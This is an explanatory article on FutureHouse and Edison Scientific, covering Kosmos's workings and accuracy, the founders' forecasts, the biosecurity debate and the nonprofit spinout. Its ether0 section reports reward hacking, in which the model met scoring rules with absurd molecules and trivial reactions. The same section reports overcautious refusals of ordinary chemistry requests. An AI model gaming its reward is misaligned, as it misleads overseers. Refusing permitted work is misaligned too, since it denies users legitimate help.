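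He thinks the main difficulty is sensing. A biologist tilts a tube towards the light to see what is in it, which is hard for a robot with a camera. A broken gasket in his own laboratory once leached a chemical into cell cultures and spoiled the results, and a robot could easily miss such a fault. He expects AI to match human thinking before robots match human hands and eyes, because movement and the senses have been evolving for about 500 million years and human thought for only a few million.

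White was less interested in removing people completely. He said that laboratories may reach about 98% automation, and that automating the last step takes a lot of work for very little extra output when a person can do it in two minutes. So both men expected people to keep working at the bench for some time, but only Rodriques gave a date for useful general-purpose robots. In December 2025 he still called laboratory robots potentially transformative but "not at all there yet".

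Specialised robots can already do more. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden chose questions about brewer's yeast, designed experiments and interpreted the results with minimal human help. It uses Eve, a robot originally built for drug discovery. The system is an advance in autonomous research, but it isn't the robot Rodriques described, because yeast is much easier for a robot to handle than a mouse.

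### How Kosmos works

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released on 5 November 2025, is the best test of the founders' progress. It does no physical experiments. On Hard Fork, Rodriques divided science into three steps, which are deciding what data to gather, gathering it, and drawing conclusions, and said that Kosmos does the last step. He had spent six months of his doctorate at a desk doing that work.

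Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a run as a repeated cycle:

1. A scientist supplies a research objective and a dataset of up to about five gigabytes.
2. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks at once. Some agents search the literature and others write code to analyse the data.
3. It adds summaries of their results to a "world model", a structured record of what the run has found so far.
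4. It uses this record to choose the next tasks, and repeats the cycle until it judges the objective complete.
5. It writes three or four reports, in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

A run lasts up to 12 hours and, on average, reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Language agents lose track of long tasks, so the world model keeps a shared record that lets about 200 separate agent runs work towards one goal.

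Rodriques and White (2025) wrote in *Announcing Edison Scientific* that virtually everything they had tried had "just worked", with few exceptions. But Latent Space reports that the team's attempts at Kosmos failed for weeks and succeeded only when the team added data analysis to the literature searches.

### Where "six months in a day" comes from

Edison says Kosmos can do six months of a scientist's work in a day. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) explain in *Kosmos* that they ran the system for early users and asked how long the users would have needed to reach the same conclusions. Seven answers, for runs of 20 cycles, averaged 6.14 months. Rodriques and Hinks call such estimates "intrinsically suspect" and say the figure shocked them, but they offer two checks on it.

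One estimate comes from calculating how long Kosmos's work would take a scientist. At 15 minutes per paper, reading 1,500 papers would take 375 hours. At two hours per data analysis, the average of 166 analyses would take 332 hours. Together that is about four months of full-time work. This measures how much Kosmos does rather than how much it achieves, since a good scientist would skip most of those papers and many of the analyses.

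The other check uses three findings that researchers had already made and Kosmos reproduced. Rodriques and Hinks estimate that the original work behind each finding took about four months, but they do not know how much of that time the researchers spent on the finding itself. One of the three findings may also have been in the training data of the models behind Kosmos, since its preprint appeared before the data ended, although Kosmos did not look it up during the run. On Hard Fork, Rodriques said the six-month estimate came from how long researchers had taken to make their findings. According to his announcement, however, that method gave four months, and the six-month estimate came from the survey.

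None of these estimates accounts for the time people then spend checking the results. A typical report contains three or four findings with about 25 claims each, and Mitchener and colleagues say that experts take a long time to pick out the valuable ones. In 2024, White suggested that a fairer comparison would be to give a PhD student the same tools as the AI and see how well the student did. "Months of analysis" is a reasonable description of the work Kosmos attempts, but without such a comparison, nobody has shown that it saves a scientist six months.

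### How often Kosmos is right

To measure accuracy, the team asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation, combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
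| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Only a little over half of Kosmos's interpretations were right, which isn't apparent from the overall figure. This is its most important weakness because interpretations, or statements of what the results mean, are the closest of the three to discoveries. With just 19 examples, the true rate could easily be 40% or 75%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos often mistakes statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones. They add that the test does not show whether Kosmos chose the most useful analyses.

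Edison Scientific's *Accelerating science at scale* repeats the six-month claim and reports "80% reproducibility". The 80% is the overall score, which also includes literature claims and interpretations, so the name is misleading.

FutureHouse tried to teach its systems better judgement by asking people to rate hypotheses. Latent Space reports that this failed because people responded to tone and specific details, and paid too little attention to what would change if the hypothesis were true. The team then turned to records of which discoveries users clicked on and downloaded.

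One of the seven published discoveries shows Kosmos at its best. Researchers gave it data on gene activity in the brains of young and old mice, and asked why ageing harms the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's disease often begins. Kosmos found that neurons there make fewer flippases as they age. Flippases are proteins that keep a certain fatty molecule on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos proposed that, without enough of them, the molecule appears on the outside and acts as an "eat me" signal to the brain's immune cells. The researchers who had collected the data had not noticed this.

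The team found the same pattern, though weaker, in another group's mouse data, and a similar one in data from people with Alzheimer's. These checks support the finding that gene activity changes, but they do not show that the change leads immune cells to eat the neurons. Edison was still testing that in the laboratory in November 2025.

Another discovery needed more human help. The team ran Kosmos for 35 cycles on data from Alzheimer's patients but preferred the account it had generated after eight cycles. The team also wrote new titles and summaries before Kosmos produced the final report.

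*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) gives the most detailed outside criticism. It tests three hypotheses that Kosmos produced about radiation and cancer by checking whether the genes Kosmos picked were better predictors than genes picked at random.

- **Cell repair:** Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps to prevent cancer. The data covered only four cell lines, and about three quarters of random gene sets showed a relationship at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the hypothesis false.
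- **Breast cancer:** Kosmos named two genes that might predict how 16 cell lines respond. One, CDO1, did better than 99.6% of random genes. The other, OGT, was unremarkable.
- **Prostate cancer:** A set of 12 genes predicted which patients' cancer would return better than about 98% of random sets, but the difference in risk between patients was not unusually large. They judged this result uncertain.

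Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate. Nusrat and Nusrat also used the same data as Kosmos, so even the CDO1 result needs a test on new cells. But their analysis took little more than ordinary statistics, and Kosmos had presented the false hypothesis as an interesting discovery. They recommend treating Kosmos's reports as ideas to check, which is close to the advice Rodriques gives users.

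### How the forecasts have held up

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Rodriques | Semi-autonomous AIs for research within ten years | Met early for reading and data analysis; people still supply data and do most laboratory work |
| Late 2024 | Rodriques | Possibly high-quality discoveries within two to three years | Largely met in the laboratory; no proven benefit to patients |
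| Late 2024 | Rodriques | Robots that use ordinary laboratory equipment within five years | Open until 2029 |
| Late 2024 | Rodriques | Nobel-level discoveries by 2050 | Open |
| December 2024 | White | No system within ten years that people can send off to annotate the metagenome | Holding so far; open until 2034 |
| November 2025 | Both | The 2023 vision "feels immediately within reach" | Right about analysis, early for the full cycle of research |
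| December 2025 | Rodriques | Curing all disease in a decade is "crazy"; a huge advance in thirty years is plausible | Open |

In 2023 the founders expected semi-autonomous research to take ten years, but Robin and Kosmos did parts of it within two. Other groups have built comparable systems. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenScientist, a free system that experts evaluated on five biomedical problems. In one, it built a model from blood proteins that predicted survival in a group of patients whose data it had not used. Roberts, who also worked on Kosmos, and her colleagues say OpenScientist does in minutes what takes people months.

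Progress has been fastest where a computer can run the experiment. UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) describes a system called The AI Scientist that completes every step of a research project, but only in computer science. The British research agency ARIA (2026) tested an AI researcher in virtual worlds where every experiment had a cost. It found that reasoning ability rose sharply over six months, though results varied widely between models and worlds.

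White's metagenome forecast is the most likely of the forecasts to be proved wrong by this progress, because reading genetic sequences and guessing what they do is largely computer work. Confirming the guesses would still take experiments. In August 2026 Zitnik described the full loop in biomedicine, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal".

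## Misuse, nonprofit status and the Edison spinout

Rodriques and White accept that a system that can find treatments could also help someone do harm. Rodriques mostly talks about safeguards and the difficulty of laboratory work. White tested GPT-4 and a later model for OpenAI, so he talks more about what the models could do.

### What Rodriques says about misuse

On the day FutureHouse launched, Rodriques told Bloomberg that people might use AI to come up with weapons and that FutureHouse would "have an obligation" to put safeguards in place, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Bets AI Will Shake Up Scientific Research* (2023).

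A year later Freethink asked him how he would stop people from using an AI scientist to make biological weapons. He said he was concerned about the long run, and that FutureHouse checked whether its models were dangerous before releasing them. In the short term, he thought the main barrier was the wet lab, because anyone who wants to do something dangerous in biology needs a good one and the right materials.

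In March 2025 he told Duoto that some people worried about biosecurity assume FutureHouse's work will be dangerous. He repeated that in biology an idea does nothing until someone makes it in the physical world. But he conceded that curing disease means manipulating human biology, and that anyone who can do that can also create very dangerous things.

The laboratory barrier may be weaker than he suggested. White told Latent Space in January 2026 that an AI system doesn't necessarily need its own automated laboratory, because it can email a company that does experiments for hire. He was talking about ordinary research, but this option means the barrier depends partly on how carefully such companies check their customers.

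### White's tests of GPT-4 and o1

White's early alarm about GPT-4 faded, then returned when he connected the model to tools. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the protections OpenAI was building "had no influence whatsoever" once the model could call tools. This matters for FutureHouse, which builds agents, because a safeguard that works on a chatbot may fail on an agent built from the same model.

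White later helped test o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. By then OpenAI had standard benchmarks for dangerous abilities, so he tried stranger ideas. The model nearly completed them but kept getting stuck on one step. He expected the next release to get past such steps, and thought it was closer to doing so in biology than in chemistry. OpenAI had reported that o1 beat people on ProtocolQA, a FutureHouse test of laboratory planning.

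FutureHouse's benchmarks therefore measure AI's potential for harm as well as its progress. As part of its work on the risks of advanced AI, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.9 million over two years for FutureHouse to test how well language models do biology research.

### The reaction to ChemCrow

ChemCrow drew the government's attention soon after White and his colleagues released it in 2023. White said the paper caused a great deal of anxiety about AI, and he ended up visiting the White House. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, presented the paper to the president in a 30-minute meeting, according to Latent Space's show notes.

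White also met officials from several security agencies, who asked him how such a system would affect explosives, or the time a country needs to build a nuclear weapon. He told them he wasn't really sure. He thought they had come to him because so few people were experts in both AI and science. ChemCrow's best-known product was an insect repellent, so the officials were probably more worried about later systems than about ChemCrow itself.

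### Are the fears overstated?

White took a more relaxed view on the Pauling Principle podcast in 2025, according to a third-party summary by Live Forever Club. He reportedly believes current biosecurity risks are overstated because nature remains the best bioengineer, and sees a subtler threat in people handing their judgement over to AI.

White's own words on Latent Space a few months later were more cautious. He said the question in 2023 was whether a lack of knowledge was holding back people who wanted to cause harm, and his answer was basically no, because most of the information was already public. People then worried that models would pass on practical laboratory skills that nobody writes down. White saw some risk in that, but thought that other groups had tested it well and that AI companies had added filters.

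He was more concerned about models that help with experiments in real time or with the computational work. Some scenarios that had seemed far-fetched two years earlier were now realistic, and he didn't think anyone had solved the problem. When a host asked whether people should spend more time on it, he said he gets "waves of angst" but had not fully formed an opinion.

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rejects a similar claim, that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist. "We can do worse than nature," he told the 80,000 Hours podcast. His main evidence is the viruses that researchers designed with Evo. They infect only bacteria, but Moulange says they worked better than the best natural ones and that one was about 7% different from anything known.

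Moulange also points out that the Soviet Union very likely produced large quantities of smallpox as a weapon. This is a stronger reply to White than the Evo viruses because smallpox is a natural disease, and people can misuse natural diseases even if nature is the best bioengineer.

Moulange also doubts that practical knowledge will remain a barrier. He cites the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from the nonprofit SecureBio about why laboratory experiments have gone wrong. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, while an OpenAI model scored about 45% in early 2025. White had named this kind of troubleshooting as a growing concern, so the two largely agree on this point.

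### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether people with little laboratory experience can do the work by hand, which a written test cannot show. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, attempting five tasks that together model the process of making a virus.

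About half of the participants could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

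People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task than people without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

Everyone in the trial had laboratory access, which Rodriques had called the bottleneck, but 94% still failed, so beginners evidently lack skill as well as a laboratory. The trial cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the skill and is the kind of user FutureHouse has in mind. The models tested were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

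Other studies found larger effects. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI outperformed experts on biology tasks done at a computer. So AI clearly helps beginners plan and answer questions, but the evidence that it helps them carry out the work is much weaker.

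### Handing over judgement

The founders' products show why White worries that people will give up their judgement. Kosmos backs its statements with links, but many of its interpretations are wrong. Rodriques told Duoto that scientists should question a model that sounds authoritative, just as they should question a person who does. He suspected that people who trust models without thinking may also trust other people that way.

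White told Latent Space that at some point a person has to decide whether a piece of science is good. When a host asked why it had to be a person, he admitted that perhaps it didn't.

### How ether0 exploited its training

White ran into a small version of the alignment problem while building ether0, FutureHouse's chemistry model. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained by reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program scores each one, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The model therefore learns to give answers that score well, whether or not they are useful to a chemist.

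One task was to design a molecule with a given number of each kind of atom. White said the model kept getting the count right with absurd structures, including chains of six nitrogen atoms that he considered impossible. A colleague later sent him a new paper in *Nature* on the synthesis of a six-nitrogen molecule. White still called the model's answers "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted.

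In another task, the model had to propose a reaction that would produce a given molecule. The team kept tightening the rules, and the model kept getting round them:

| Rule for the starting materials | What the model did |
|---|---|
| No restriction | Started from the target molecule with one atom missing |
| At least one must be on sale | Added nitrogen gas, which is on sale but takes no part in the reaction |
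| The one on sale must take part | Used a simple acid reaction that moved one atom |

The team eventually required every starting material to be available for purchase, and White ended up building a huge catalogue of chemicals so the program could check this. He said many of the models they trained exploited some other flaw in the setup.

The team could spot these tricks because a chemist can see that they are silly. Judging whether a hypothesis is good is much harder, and the clicks and downloads that Kosmos's developers have used as feedback are a looser measure than a count of atoms. Learning chemistry did not make ether0 follow its designers' intentions, and people had to keep correcting the rules, although Rodriques had suggested in 2023 that building an AI scientist would help make AI better aligned.

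### The safeguards they have published

Anyone can download ether0. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ether0* that they had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, mainly for internationally controlled chemicals, and had tested it for misuse. They judged the model to be little or no help with the practical side of running reactions, and said that FutureHouse monitors and filters the agents on its own platform.

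The refusals also block a lot of ordinary chemistry. In tests for *MolRGen* (2026), a benchmark for designing molecules, researchers gave ether0 1,000 prompts several times each, and it refused 983 of them at least once. It refused about 11% of all attempts to design a molecule and about 40% of requests to predict a molecule's properties. These tests show that ether0 is overcautious, but they don't show that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. Someone who downloads the model could also try to train the refusals out of it.

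Neither FutureHouse nor Edison appears to have published a general safety policy, or a misuse evaluation of Robin or Kosmos. Rodriques told Freethink that they test systems before a release, so they may test these two privately, but outsiders cannot check the results.

### From nonprofit to company

In the 2023 announcement, Rodriques wrote that nonprofit status gave FutureHouse "a unique ability to prioritize responsible use of AI", which would be critical to avoid helping bad actors. Nonprofit status also left FutureHouse free to pursue its long-term mission instead of products such as drugs.

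By March 2025 he was stressing the quality of the technology. He told Duoto that FutureHouse was a nonprofit because he didn't want to "end up in a commercialization cycle". In the same interview he said that commercial demand would probably force FutureHouse to spin out a company at some point, and that universities do this all the time.

FutureHouse launched Edison less than eight months later. Rodriques and White wrote that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had shown interest in FutureHouse's agents. Users of the platform, which had opened in May, kept asking for higher usage limits than FutureHouse could support. The founders did not think charitable money should pay for building a product, handling payments and supporting customers. Investors could provide more money faster, leaving donations for basic research that nobody else would fund.

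Part of the team moved to Edison. Rodriques and White said they would run both organisations "for the time being", with "strict controls" to manage conflicts of interest and prevent private benefit, the use of a charity's assets to enrich the people who run it. The controls matter because the two men were on both sides of the deal. The announcement gives no details of the controls, such as who negotiated for FutureHouse, what Edison paid for the technology or whether FutureHouse owns part of the company.

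### Edison and FutureHouse since the split

Edison raised $70 million in December 2025, at a valuation of $250 million according to Rachel Metz of Bloomberg. Spark Capital and Triatomic Capital led the round with a large biotech investor, and the heads of several leading AI companies also invested. In *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*, Rodriques and White (2025) wrote, "We want cures for all diseases by mid-century." Rodriques was more cautious on Hard Fork eight days later.

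They also promised academics and students 650 free credits a month, enough for three runs of Kosmos, though they could not guarantee this forever. On the same day they released a new version of PaperQA as open-source software.

Edison has since moved closer to the drug industry. It announced a partnership with the drug company Incyte in May 2026, according to its news page. In June it agreed to create new biotech companies with Population Health Partners, the investment firm behind the obesity-drug company Metsera. Edison Scientific (2026) said the two would use Kosmos for everything from choosing ideas to preparing documents for regulators. They are starting with a drug already in clinical trials. In October Edison announced a deal that gives Kosmos access to Pfizer's research data, according to Simplify's *Edison Scientific*.

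FutureHouse now describes its flagship programme as a postdoctoral fellowship that gives young researchers AI tools and academic advisers. It also does basic research and develops training to help scientists use AI. The agents it built are now part of Edison's platform, and FutureHouse has access to Edison's technology.

FutureHouse calls the two organisations independent, with a shared office but separate missions, operations and governance. Their boards and accounts may well be separate, but in autumn 2026 Edison Scientific still listed Rodriques as a director and the chief executive of both.

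### Does the spinout fit what they said before?

Rodriques told people to expect a spinout before it happened, and White agreed when a Latent Space host suggested that Edison had always been "kind of the plan". Under that plan, a nonprofit does the early research and a company develops whatever works. White added that AI research has become so expensive that FutureHouse may not be able to repeat this.

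The split also fits their argument about money. Drug companies can pay for software, so it makes sense to save donations for research that has no buyer.

The founders had predicted a spinout, but it fits less well with their reasons for making FutureHouse a nonprofit. Rodriques had wanted to protect the technology from commercial pressure, but Edison now develops and sells it. He had also argued that a nonprofit was better placed to put responsible use first, and the spinout announcement doesn't explain how a company with investors would do the same.

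A company is not necessarily worse than a nonprofit at preventing misuse. FutureHouse released ether0 as a nonprofit and can no longer recall it or monitor its use, whereas Edison can monitor how people use Kosmos and cut off their access. But safety and revenue will sometimes conflict, for instance if a misuse test would delay a product that a large customer wants. Neither organisation has explained publicly who would decide in such a case, or whether FutureHouse would have any say.
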